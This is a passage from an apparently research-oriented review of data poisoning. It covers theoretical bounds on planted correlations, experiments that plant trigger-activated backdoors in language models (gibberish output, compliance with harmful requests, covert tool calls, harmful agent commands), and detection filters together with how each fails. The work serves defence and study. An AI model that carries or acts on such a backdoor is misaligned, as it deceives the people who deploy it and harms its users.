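The group with the very rare signal is guaranteed to succeed on at least 99% of inputs. If the classifier is somewhat suboptimal (ε = 0.1), the guarantee drops only to 98.5%.

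For the common signal, the formula gives a lower bound of −899% on the success rate, which isn't useful because it holds for any attack. The bound is so low because ordinary examples with the signal outnumber the group's by ten to one, and in the worst case they all have the same rival label. The attack could still work. If the target label were already as probable as any other on those inputs, Δ would be zero and an optimal classifier would always give the target label.

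Rearranging the formula shows that a share α = Δξ/(1 − S + Δξ) of the data is enough to guarantee a success level of S. In the worst case, 0.01% of the data is enough for 90% success if the group's signal has a density of 0.00001, but the share rises to 9.1% if the density is 0.01.

Hardt and colleagues also cover groups that can't change labels, which corresponds to a correct-label attack. Members whose examples already have the target label add the signal, and the others do nothing. The bound for an optimal classifier is then

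S ≥ 1 − ((1 − p) / (p·α)) · ξ,

where p is the smallest probability that the target label has for any ordinary input. If p is 0.1, the group with the very rare signal can still count on 91% success. But for clear photographs p is close to zero, since hardly anyone would label a picture of a frog "ship", and the guarantee disappears. It therefore can't explain how the checkerboard pattern of the previous section succeeded with 20 correctly labeled images. An optimal classifier in this theory treats every input separately, whereas a neural network that has seen the pattern on ships may also respond to it on frogs.

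Hardt and colleagues tested their predictions on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained a language model more than 2,000 times to tag the résumés with ten information technology skills. When the group could change both text and labels, it needed fewer than 100 edited résumés for nearly perfect success. When it could change only the text, it needed a few hundred. The position of the inserted token in the résumé hardly mattered, as long as the token occurred nowhere else in the collection.

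Two further results support the idea that a planted signal competes with whatever else predicts the label. The group needed fewer edits when some of the other résumés had randomized labels, which weakened the genuine clues. It also needed fewer when the model was trained more thoroughly, which is a problem for defenders because developers usually want a better-trained model.

### Small samples and competing groups

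The signal-planting bound assumes unlimited data, so it depends on the group's share, not its headcount. It is the same for one person in a thousand as for a thousand in a million. Gauthier and colleagues derived a version for finite samples that a group can calculate in advance from its own members' data.

Their version treats each form that the signal can take separately, for instance the same mark on different kinds of résumé. Let n be the number of members and N the size of the training set. For a given form, let q be its share of the group's edited data, and let D be how far the strongest rival label leads the target label on that form in the group's original data, as a share of all examples. The group can count on planting that form if

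(n/N)·(q − 2R(n)) − ((N − n)/N)·(D + 2R(n) + 2R(N − n)) − ε/(1 − ε) > 0.

R(k) is a margin of error for estimates from k examples and shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. The guaranteed success is the share of the edited data whose form passes this test, minus two more margins of error. As the group grows, one form after another passes, so guaranteed success rises in steps. If many forms have slightly different thresholds, the steps merge into the smooth curves that poisoning experiments usually produce.

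The margins of error make this guarantee hard to obtain for groups with a small share of the data. For a signal with a single form, two labels, an optimal classifier and 95% confidence, a group of 1,000 members has an R(n) of about 0.05, or five percentage points, while its share of the data is only 0.1%. To pass the test with the very rare signal, a group with that share would need about 11 million members in a dataset of 11 billion. A group needs that many to be sure of success beforehand, but it may succeed with far fewer, as the résumé experiments did with fewer than 100 edits. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that their margins can be loose for rare events and that sharper ones exist. They also point out that at an equal share, a group on a larger platform has more members and can make better estimates, so larger platforms may be more vulnerable.

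When several groups try to influence the same classifier, Battiloro and colleagues subtract a second penalty from each group's guarantee. For an optimal classifier, this penalty depends on how many of the other groups' edited examples contain the group's signal. It equals the largest such share in any other group, multiplied by the combined size of the groups with different target labels and divided by this group's size. If two groups of equal size want different labels and 10% of the second group's edited examples happen to contain the first group's signal, the first group's guarantee falls by 10 percentage points. If both groups use the same signal, it falls by 100 points, leaving no guarantee. So two attackers who both chose the token "cf" but wanted different labels would obstruct each other. *Sync or Sink* (2025) derives a similar penalty for two groups.

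*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) combines the two extensions in a bound that covers several groups and finite samples. A group can calculate this bound with only partial knowledge of what the others are doing. In experiments, the bound held for classifiers trained on synthetic data and on US census data.

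### Spare capacity

These bounds describe what an optimal classifier would do with the poisoned data, but not whether a real model can learn the planted correlation while keeping its ordinary predictions intact. Manoj and Blum answered that question in 2021 for problems with two labels, using what they call memorization capacity, which is roughly a model's ability to memorize labels for inputs unlike any in its normal data. According to Hardt and colleagues' summary, a fixed number of poisoned points is sufficient if this capacity is large enough. Gauthier and colleagues add that linear models with more parameters than they need have more of this capacity and are more susceptible.

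A linear image classifier shows where the spare capacity comes from. The classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the results, and gives the target label if the total is positive. Suppose one corner pixel is black, with brightness 0, in every ordinary image. Its weight v has no effect on predictions for those images, so fitting them doesn't constrain v, and an attacker can use it freely.

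Let the attacker brighten the corner to s in k images and give them the target label. If the rest of each image contributes −m to the total, the classifier gives the target label when s·v is greater than m. Training usually includes regularization, a penalty on large weights, which here adds λv² to the total error. With a common measure of error (the hinge loss), raising v slightly reduces the error on the poisoned images at a rate of k·s and increases the penalty at a rate of 2λv. If the other weights stay fixed, v settles where the two rates are equal, at ks/(2λ), unless it has already fitted the poisoned images comfortably. The attack therefore succeeds if

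k > 2λm / s².

With λ = 5, m = 2 and s = 1, the attacker needs more than 20 images. Doubling the brightness lowers this threshold to 5, and doubling the penalty raises it to 40. Without a penalty, one image is enough.

The number of ordinary images does not appear in this condition because none of them contains a bright corner. This assumes that the developer adds the penalty to the total error. If the developer adds it to the average error instead, each poisoned image counts for less against the penalty as the dataset grows, so the attacker has to poison a fixed share of the data.

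Neural networks are much more complicated, but some experiments are consistent with this. According to Gauthier and colleagues, a 2024 study by Cinà and colleagues found that classifiers with stronger regularization generally resisted poisoning better, though they were slightly less accurate on clean data. The checkerboard attack also worked better with a stronger pattern, and its effectiveness varied with the network's architecture. The subgroup attacks did more damage to a larger network.

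Capacity makes a backdoor possible but doesn't ensure that training will produce one. A model may also have plenty of capacity without any obvious unused part such as the corner pixel. In the linear case, at least, a developer who dropped that pixel from the inputs would also remove the weight the attacker needs.

### A few hundred documents in a language model

Large language models have high capacity, and developers train them on text that anyone can contribute to. Until recently, researchers generally assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that text. This would make large models hard to attack, because even 0.1% of their training data is an enormous amount of text.

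In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published evidence against this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave larger models proportionally more text, as developers commonly do, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. In total they trained 72 models, running each combination three times and adding some runs that varied the amount of clean text.

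Souly and colleagues planted a very simple behavior, which was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained the beginning of a real text, then the trigger, then random tokens (words or fragments of words). They compared the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

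The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack was not weakened even when the poisoning rate was about 20 times lower.

The signal-planting bound is consistent with this. If a trigger never occurs in ordinary text, ξ is zero, and the guarantee for an optimal classifier is 100% at any poisoned share above zero. But the bound doesn't explain why 100 documents were too few, because it assumes a learner with access to all the exact probabilities. A real model has to learn the correlation through many small adjustments. Souly and colleagues suspect that it needs a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned text. In a smaller experiment, where a 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch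 from English to German after a trigger, putting many poisoned examples into the same adjustment increased the total number of poisoned examples required.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on examples of the behavior they want. The poisoned examples taught the model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For a fixed number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how often the attack worked.

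Souly and colleagues tested only a narrow set of behaviors and did not check whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

### More complicated behavior needs more poison

Experiments from 2026 suggest that 250 is far too low for some behaviors. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to make a 4-billion-parameter model secretly call a software tool when it saw a trigger. A run counted as successful if the attack worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common only at about 1,000 or more. The count again mattered more than the share, since runs with too few poisoned examples failed even when those examples made up nearly half of the data. However, the amount of clean data varied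 only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

Clean data also kept the backdoor conditional on the trigger in these runs. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the planted behavior was no longer well hidden. An attacker therefore needs a minimum number of poisoned examples and, if the backdoor must stay hidden, enough clean data.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poison in a model's initial training data could make it run a harmful command later, when it operates a computer as an agent. Models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were each trained on 100 billion tokens, followed by three stages of clean training. The poisoning rate was 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path in the user's request, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of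 test prompts in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, it succeeded on only 10.5% even in the largest model.

These rates use a looser standard for success than the earlier ones, because Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the command appeared at least once. The tests of the two triggers also differed in more than rarity, so the gap between them doesn't necessarily contradict the rule that rare signals are easier to plant. The file path was part of what the user asked for, while the rare string was in background text attached to an unrelated task.

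The rare-string attack on the largest model succeeded on 1.4% of prompts with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. It succeeded on 0.8% with 50,000, a lower rate that Hu and colleagues attribute to chance because they trained only one model at each of these levels. A comparable model trained with the full 500,000 reached 20%. All three model sizes were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the number of poisoned documents an attack needs would stay constant as models and datasets grow together.

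To get even 250 documents into a training set, an attacker has to post far more than 250 times. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text posted in web comments has about a 0.13% chance of getting through collection and filtering. At that rate, placing 250 documents would require posting on roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. Placing the 500,000 documents in Hu and colleagues' main experiment would require posting on about 385 million pages.

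## Can a planted correlation be detected from the training data?

The simplest way to look for poison in a training set is to count how often each feature occurs with each label. Counting works well against a trigger word that an attacker has planted thousands of times, but less well when there are fewer poisoned examples. It also can't distinguish an unusual association that someone planted from one that arose by accident.

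### Scoring one word at a time

He and colleagues, who compared poisoning to the spurious correlations involving negation words, turned that comparison into a defence. They start from a principle that other researchers had proposed for finding quirks in datasets, which is that a single word should reveal almost nothing about the label. The defence then looks for words that violate the principle most severely:

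1. For each word, count the training examples that contain it. Call this number n.
2. Find p̂, the share of those n examples that have a particular label, and p, the share of all training examples that have it.
3. Turn the difference into a z-score, z = (p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n).
4. Flag the words with the most extreme z-scores, and discard the training examples that combine a flagged word with the label it favors.

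The denominator is the standard deviation that p̂ would have if the word were unrelated to the label. In the poisoned spam data, 150 of the 200 emails with the word W are legitimate, compared with 5,100 of all 10,100 emails. The z-score of W for the label "legitimate" is therefore

z = (0.75 − 0.505) / √(0.505 × 0.495 / 200) = 0.245 / 0.0354 ≈ 6.9.

The word's score was 0 before the attack and 6.9 after it. Chance alone would almost never produce a score that high. Among 20,000 words unrelated to the label, only about one would score above 4 or below -4.

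But many words in email really are related to the label. If "prize" occurred in 400 spam emails and 20 legitimate ones, its z-score for "spam" would be 18.7, so any cutoff low enough to catch W would also flag "prize". He and colleagues set their cutoff at about 18 standard deviations from the average score. That cutoff would not flag W, because the scores of unrelated words alone have a standard deviation of about 1, and words like "prize" increase it.

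Even if the developer flagged W, discarding the legitimate emails that contain it would remove 50 genuine emails along with the 100 poisoned ones, and W would then occur only in spam. Discarding every email with W would avoid this new false association but remove 100 genuine emails in total.

### Results on four text datasets

He and colleagues tested the defence on film reviews, potentially offensive social media posts, news articles, and pairs of questions and sentences, where the task is to decide whether the sentence answers the question. They poisoned 20% of each training set by inserting rare words such as "mb", inserting a fixed sentence, or rewriting examples in the rare sentence structure that Qi and colleagues used as a trigger. When they fine-tuned BERT, a widely used language model, on the poisoned data without a defence, every attack succeeded at least 95.9% of the time.

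Word scores found 100%, after rounding, of the poisoned examples with inserted words or sentences. They also found about 99% of the examples with the rare sentence structure in three of the datasets, probably because the structure makes words like "when" and "if" unusually common with the target label. On the news articles, however, word scores missed 25.9% of these examples.

To catch more of them, He and colleagues also scored grammatical features. A parser divides each sentence into nested phrases, and each feature is the path from the whole sentence down to one word's part of speech. Filtering by grammar and then by words reduced the share missed on the news articles to 7.2%.

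| Dataset | Rewritten examples missed by word scores | Missed by both filters together | Attack success after both filters | Same test on an unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1.2% | 0.5% | 29.7% | 16.9% |
| Offensive posts | 1.2% | 1.2% | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| News articles | 25.9% | 7.2% | 99.5% | 4.1% |
| Questions and sentences | 0.5% | 0.5% | 19.1% | 3.9% |

The last column is necessary because the rewriting itself causes models to make mistakes, even without poisoning. On the offensive posts, an unpoisoned model makes almost as many of the same mistakes, so the attack's 59.3% success rate doesn't mean the defence failed. Against inserted words and sentences, the filtered models were also within about a percentage point of the unpoisoned ones.

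Removing most of the poisoned examples may not stop the attack. On the news articles, the filters caught about 93% of the rewritten examples, but roughly 1,550 remained, about 2% of the filtered data, and the attack worked as well as before. On the questions and sentences, only about 100 poisoned examples survived. BERT then gave the target label to 19.1% of the attacked inputs, while RoBERTa, a similar model, did so for 60.3%. Whether a filter looks adequate can therefore depend on which model the developer trains afterwards.

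The filters also discarded clean data. Word scores alone removed 0% to 26.5% of the clean examples, and both filters together removed 3.5% to 37.6%. One of the worst cases for word scores was the trigger sentence "I watched this movie", probably because those words are common in film reviews. Average accuracy on clean test data hardly changed, but the average could hide losses on unusual inputs.

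### What a 20% poisoning rate leaves untested

At a poisoning rate of 20%, the film reviews contained about 13,500 poisoned examples. If a trigger word always occurs with the target label, p̂ is 1 and the z-score simplifies to √(n(1 − p)/p), which is √n when there are two equally common labels. A word that appeared in all 13,500 poisoned reviews and nowhere else would therefore score about 116. The score would fall to about 16 with 250 poisoned examples and 4.5 with 20.

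The size of the dataset affects the scores of ordinary words but not the trigger's. If a developer collected 100 times as much email, "prize" would occur 100 times as often and its z-score would rise tenfold, from 18.7 to 187. A trigger in 100 poisoned emails would still score about 10. So when the number of poisoned examples stays fixed, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments with language models, the trigger stands out less as the dataset grows.

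He and colleagues also tested lower poisoning rates on two of the datasets, with the rare sentence structure as the trigger and word scores as the filter. At a rate of 1%, the filter missed 0.4% of the poisoned examples among the questions and sentences, and the attack's success rate fell from 87.1% to 4.4%. On the film reviews, it missed 17.1% of about 670 poisoned examples, and the success rate fell only from 75.6% to 38.2%. The filter discarded about a fifth of the clean data in both cases. Two rival methods, which look for unusual examples in a neural network's internal representations, missed 72% and 99% of the poisoned questions and sentences at a rate of 1%, although each had missed less than 3% at a rate of 20%.

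These tests leave out attacks that use a few hundred examples or fewer, correct-label attacks, and triggers based on writing style. In these tests, the defence worked as well against more common trigger words as against rare ones. A filter based on single words should fail when the poison leaves each word's counts unchanged, as in the concealed attack on "James Bond" or an adaptation of associative poisoning to pairs of words. He and colleagues acknowledge that defenders may have to invent new features for new attacks.

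### Planted features can look like ordinary ones

Better features might close some of these gaps, but Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no detector can work without assumptions about the attack or the data. They reason that a trigger is just another feature, and datasets contain many features that predict a label without defining it.

They illustrate this with two attacks on classifiers trained on ImageNet. In one, they pasted hats onto some training images of cats without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the classifier's prediction toward "cat". In the other, they didn't change the training data, and adding a tennis ball to a picture was enough to make a classifier choose the class "tennis ball". Other researchers had found that antlers do the same for the class "deer" in CIFAR-10.

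Suppose two developers have identical datasets that include photographs of cats in hats. In the first, the cats' owners dressed them up, and in the second, an attacker faked the pictures. Any detector must return the same answer for both datasets. If it flags the hats, it gives the first developer a false alarm, and if it doesn't, it misses the attack on the second. The same problem arises with W, which might be the name of a charity that sent 100 harmless newsletters.

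This is consistent with the older theory of robust statistics, whose guarantees against corrupted data assume that the clean data has a known structure, such as a bell-shaped distribution. Nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs, so Khaddaj and colleagues examined the assumptions that existing defences rely on instead, and how each can fail.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
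| Poisoned examples stand apart in the network's internal representations | The attacker designs them to blend in |
| The trigger has a particular form, such as a small patch | The attacker uses something else, such as a hat |
| Training on the poison doesn't improve accuracy on clean data | The poisoned examples have correct labels |
| The model can do well using only features that occur in more examples than the attacker can poison | Good accuracy also depends on rare features |

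The defence by He and colleagues also assumes that extreme correlations between simple features and labels are undesirable wherever they come from. That may be true for "nobody" in inference data, but it would be a poor rule for "prize" in email, where the word can be a useful sign of spam.

### Searching for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption that is harder for an attacker to violate, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature is strong if adding one more training example with it greatly changes the model's predictions on other examples that have it. Let g(k) be the model's average confidence in the given label on examples with the feature, after training on exactly k other examples that have it. The feature's strength at k is then

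s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

For a successful backdoor, g is low when the training data contains none of the poisoned examples and high when it contains all of them, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. If a natural feature in the same number of examples were stronger, an attacker could use that feature instead, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason for a defence to then flag the weaker backdoor.

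To measure strength without knowing the trigger, they trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. For each image, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a network's output on that image based on which other images the network was trained on. The formula gives each training image a weight, which is large if including that image raises the output. Poisoned images have large weights for one another because they all help teach the same trigger, so the detector searches for a group of images that affect one another much more than other images affect them.

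An exact search is impractical, so they started from random groups and swapped images in and out as long as this improved the result. They repeated the search 1,000 times for each of several group sizes, then removed the 10% of images (20% in one setting) that appeared most often in the final groups.

Filtering and retraining was tested in eight settings, with poisoning rates from 1.5% to 10% and with both wrong and correct labels. Without the defence, accuracy on images with the trigger ranged from 11% to 76%. With it, accuracy was between 83% and 85%, about the same as on clean images. Accuracy on clean images fell by roughly 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

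The assumption failed at first in one setting, where the attacker had poisoned 5% of the data. Half of the poisoned examples were enough for the model to learn the trigger completely, so adding the rest made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of 50% solved the problem. But a developer who doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned wouldn't know which fraction to use, and an attacker could add enough poison for the model to learn the trigger completely from the smaller fraction too.

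Strength also doesn't distinguish useful features from useless ones. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong natural feature, since a few more pictures quickly improve accuracy on that breed. Every dataset has a strongest feature, even if nobody has poisoned it, so a high score alone is not evidence of an attack. Training 100,000 networks is also infeasible for a large model.

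### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Evidence from a much larger project suggests that natural weaknesses and planted triggers overlap, though the planted ones are usually more reliable. The US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity ran TrojAI, a multi-year program in which research teams built detectors for poisoned models. The detectors inspected finished models without access to the training data, and evaluators tested them in successive rounds on mixtures of clean and poisoned models. In the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) looked at which clean models set off false alarms.

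They counted a clean model as suspicious if at most half of the teams' best detectors classified it correctly. In nine of the first twelve rounds, 4% to 14% of the clean models were suspicious, and in the other three, 1% to 3% were. In some rounds, the suspicious models tended to have had more adversarial training, which exposes a model to slightly altered inputs so that it learns to resist them. In one round, half of the 36 suspicious models had been trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 collections available. The reviews might contain exploitable quirks, or the detectors might just have been poor at judging models trained on them.

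A more direct test used models that classify traffic signs. The evaluators searched for a patch that would make each model, clean or poisoned, misread a sign. On the poisoned models, the search sometimes found the planted trigger. Apart from those cases, patches worked about equally well on clean and poisoned models. But none of the remaining small patches on the signs succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked.

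Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack. The gap partly results from how they chose the models, since they engineered the triggers to be highly reliable and excluded models in which they weren't. When they ran detectors on some of the excluded models, weaker triggers were nearly as easy to detect as strong ones in models that answer questions about a text. For large language models, four detectors that had separated clean from poisoned models perfectly did worse on 12 models with weaker triggers, and at worst did little better than guessing. A trigger planted by an attacker who is satisfied with occasional success may therefore be harder to distinguish from an accidental one.

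Reese and colleagues also outline a causal way to search for natural weaknesses. They imagine a model that labels aerial photographs and has learned that soccer fields go with schools. A military base that builds a soccer field might then pass for a school. To find such weaknesses, they hold the true class fixed and compare the model's error rate when some other attribute changes. If M is 1 when the model makes an error and 0 otherwise, Y is the class and Z the attribute, the effect of changing Z from z′ to z is

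E[M | Z = z, Y = y] − E[M | Z = z′, Y = y].

Reese and colleagues tried this on a classifier of satellite images. For military facilities, the error rate on pictures taken between 8 and 9 o'clock differed sharply from the rate at other hours (|z| = 14.3). This difference is a causal effect only if the attributes are independent of one another and of the class, which they assume. The assumption is doubtful here because satellites may photograph different regions at different hours, which would make the region a confounder.

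### Rare groups and poison look alike

Developers want to remove poison, but they also want group robustness, which means that a model should work well for every group in the data, including rare ones. These goals conflict because natural and planted features overlap. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, found that methods for either goal can undermine the other.

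One of their experiments used a large collection of celebrity photographs to train models to recognize blond hair. Blond men make up only 0.9% of the training set, and models trained in the ordinary way tend to misclassify them. A method called Just Train Twice tries to correct this without needing to know who belongs to which group. It trains a model briefly, then trains a second model on data in which the training examples the first model got wrong are repeated many times.

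Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues poisoned 1% of the photographs by stamping a white square on pictures of men who weren't blond and labeling them "blond". The briefly trained model misclassified 96.7% of the blond men, as intended, but also 99.9% of the poisoned pictures. The method then repeated both kinds 50 times. The backdoor worked on 97.7% of test images, compared with 0.3% when the researchers kept the poison out of the repeated set.

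The 0.3% is probably partly due to the strong regularization in these models, which makes backdoors harder to learn. The boost was smaller on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, where the same method raised the attack's success rate from 0.5% to 20.4%. Another method, which looks for small clusters in the network's internal representations, raised it from 0.4% to 15.8% on those photographs.

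To test the conflict in the other direction, they used EPIc, a defence that repeatedly removes training examples whose effect on the model is unlike that of any others. On a tenth of the celebrity photographs, EPIc reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0.1% but also removed most of the blond men. Accuracy on the worst-off group was 40.5%, compared with 54.8% when the researchers prevented EPIc from removing members of the rare group. Overall accuracy was 94% either way, so a developer who checked only that number would have missed the difference. On the full collection, accuracy on the worst-off group went from 45.9% to 43.6%, a smaller loss that was within the variation between runs.

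Both results follow from the same rule of thumb, which is to single out the examples that are hard for the model to learn. Blond men are hard because most blond people in the data are women. Poisoned pictures, when there are few of them, are hard because their labels contradict everything in them except the trigger, which the model has not yet learned. A group robustness method repeats the hard examples and a poison filter deletes them, but neither has any information about why an example is hard.

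Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove a version of this for two labels. Suppose a model assigns the correct label an average probability of 95% for landbirds on land, its easiest group. If an attacker relabels some of those pictures "waterbird", the model gives the new label an average probability of 5%. It might give that label 30% for real waterbirds on land, the rare group. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it is about 3.0 for a typical poisoned picture and 1.2 for a typical picture from the rare group. Any loss cutoff low enough to select the rare group will also select the poison.

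The formal result also requires the probabilities within each group to vary little. In this example, their standard deviation must be no more than about 3 percentage points to guarantee that a random poisoned picture has a higher loss than a random waterbird on land 90% of the time. The probabilities in real models probably vary more than this, but the proof uses a conservative inequality, and the experiments show the same pattern without that guarantee.

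To use the gap between 1.2 and 3.0 to discard only the hardest examples, a developer would have to know where the rare group ends, and an attacker could choose poison that is somewhat easier to learn. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tried a related compromise on the bird photographs, using EPIc to decide which hard examples not to repeat. Getting the attack's success rate below 1% lowered accuracy on the worst-off group by more than 35 percentage points.

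They expect defences that look for easily learned features to avoid this conflict. Khaddaj and colleagues' detector and the z-score defence are close to that approach, since both look for strong patterns. But an attacker who can add only a few examples plants a weak pattern, which such defences would probably miss.

### Recent filters and trusted data

In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report much better results with a filter for collections of images and captions, but face the same difficulties. The filter combines several clues, such as whether similar images have similar captions and whether an uncommon phrase keeps recurring. It removes examples that rank as suspicious on several of these clues, and sets the number to remove without information about the attack or the poisoning rate. Across 19 attack settings, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the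 clean data. The best of three rival filters removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data.

The filter had some failures that the average doesn't show. In one setting it removed 91.3% of the poison, but the attack's success rate still rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test of another attack at various poisoning rates, it missed the poison at all four tested rates below 5%. An attacker who knew how the filter worked could sometimes evade it by rewording the captions. When Li and colleagues ran the filter on collections with no poison, it removed 5% to 10% of the examples from single sources and 20% from a mixture of sources. False alarms like these follow from the argument of Khaddaj and colleagues, since natural data also contains repeated phrases and odd pairings.

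Some researchers assume instead that the defender has extra information. In *SCR* (2026), which describes another detector of poisoned images, the developer has a small set of correctly labeled examples known to be clean. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a developer who already has examples of the trigger at work. Kaneko shows that an attacker cannot keep the rule for triggers secret, like a cryptographic key, if the rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned data. The model has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with access to the model and the same number of labeled examples can learn it as well. This helps a developer who has found the poison to block further triggers, but it doesn't help them find the poison.

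A clean reference set is useful only if it contains enough examples with the relevant feature. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suspect that typical sets, with 10 to 1,000 examples, include too few members of rare groups to stop filters from mistaking those groups for poison. The spam filter has a similar problem, because W would occur only about 10 times in 1,000 trusted emails. About 5 of those 10 emails would be legitimate if W were unrelated to spam, and 7 or 8 would be if the association in the training data were genuine. Chance could easily account for a difference that small. To separate the two possibilities by three standard deviations, the developer would need about 36 trusted emails with W, and so about 3,600 trusted emails in all.

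## What would causal feature selection do with poisoned data?

Causal feature selection restricts which features the model can use, based on each feature's place in the causal graph around the label. Some methods search for the label's Markov blanket, usually in a single dataset. On the poisoned emails, they would normally select the planted word W. Other methods compare data from several sources and keep features that predict the label in the same way in every source. These methods can exclude W, depending on how the attacker spreads the poison and on the selection rule.

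### Searching for the Markov blanket

The Markov blanket consists of the label's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. *Causality-based Feature Selection* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2019), a review of these methods, illustrates it with lung cancer. Smoking and genetics cause the disease, and coughing and fatigue are its effects. An allergy also belongs in the blanket because it is another cause of coughing. If a coughing patient has an allergy, the cough is weaker evidence of cancer. Yellow fingers are correlated with lung cancer too, but only because smoking causes both. They are outside the blanket because they give a doctor who already knows whether the patient smokes no further information about cancer.

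An algorithm can find the blanket without working out the whole causal graph. It repeatedly tests conditional independence, meaning whether a feature still says anything about the label once certain other features are known. One standard algorithm, IAMB (incremental association Markov boundary), has two phases:

1. **Growing.** Start with an empty set. Find the feature outside the set that has the strongest association with the label, given the features already in the set. Add it if the association is too strong to be chance. Repeat until no remaining feature qualifies.
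2. **Shrinking.** Test each feature in the set again, given all the others in the set. Remove it if it no longer says anything about the label. Repeat until every remaining feature passes.

The shrinking phase is necessary because a feature added later can make an earlier one redundant. If yellow fingers entered the set before smoking did, this phase would remove them.

Suppose W and "prize" are the only words IAMB can select from in the poisoned emails. "Prize", the word from the previous section, occurs in 400 spam emails and 20 legitimate ones, and no email contains both words. The chi-squared statistic is a common measure of association, and for two unrelated yes-or-no variables it exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. "Prize" scores 367 and W scores 49, so "prize" enters the set first.

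IAMB then tests W separately among emails with "prize" and emails without it. Emails with "prize" never contain W, so they provide no evidence. Among the rest, W occurs in 150 of 5,080 legitimate emails and 50 of 4,600 spam emails, which gives a score of 41.5. IAMB therefore adds W to the set too, and the shrinking phase keeps both words because neither makes the other redundant. Before the attack, W would have scored 0.2 in the same test, so IAMB would have left it out.

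### Why it selects a word that causes nothing

IAMB is working as designed. *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (Yu, Liu and Li, 2018) shows that causal methods of this type have the same objective as ordinary feature selection. Both look for the Markov blanket because it is, in theory, the best set of features for predicting the label. The attacker has made W useful for predicting labels in the training data, so a method with this objective should select it.

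The error is in the causal interpretation. The algorithm looks for the smallest set of features that makes all the others uninformative about the label. This set matches the label's causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects only if causal sufficiency and faithfulness hold. Causal sufficiency means that the data includes every common cause of two or more recorded variables. Faithfulness means that variables are independent only where the causal graph implies it.

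The poisoned emails violate causal sufficiency because their origin confounds W and the label, but the data doesn't record it. No combination of the other words accounts for the association between W and the label, so causal feature selection selects W even though it is neither a cause nor an effect of the label.

Faithfulness can also fail. *Causality and Robust Optimization* (Yabe, 2020) gives the example of a feature that always has the same value as a true cause of the label. Each is then uninformative given the other, so an algorithm may keep the copy and discard the cause. Yabe adds that developers routinely violate faithfulness by creating features through arithmetic on existing ones, such as multiplying two of them.

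Discarding redundant features gives some protection against one trick from the first section. The attacker put three rare words into the same 100 emails, and a naive Bayes filter counted them as three independent pieces of evidence. If no ordinary email contains more than one of these words, IAMB keeps two of them. Any email with both must come from the attacker, so the third word adds nothing. The filter then multiplies the odds that a message is legitimate by 2.94 twice instead of three times. A message that originally scored 95% spam drops to 69% instead of 43%, and the filter still blocks it because the cutoff is 50%. But the attacker could add more poison, and a model that considers combinations of words would learn that the two words together always mean "legitimate".

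### When another feature identifies the injected emails

IAMB would leave W out if another recorded feature identified the attacker's emails. Suppose a mark H, such as an unusual header line, appears in all 100 of them and in no other email. H scores 99, and IAMB adds it before W. Every email with H is legitimate, and among the emails without it, W is evenly divided between the labels. W therefore adds no information about the label once H is known.

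The mark could keep W out of the set without appearing in all 100 emails. If it appeared in only 80, W's score given H would be 3.3, just under the cutoff. If it appeared in 70, the score would be 6.8, and W would enter the set.

But this doesn't remove the planted correlation, because the model now learns that H means "legitimate". If H is a phrase or header that the attacker can reproduce, it works as a trigger just as well as W did. The attack fails only if H is something the attacker can't add to later messages, such as the address of a server that has since shut down.

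### How many features the data can support

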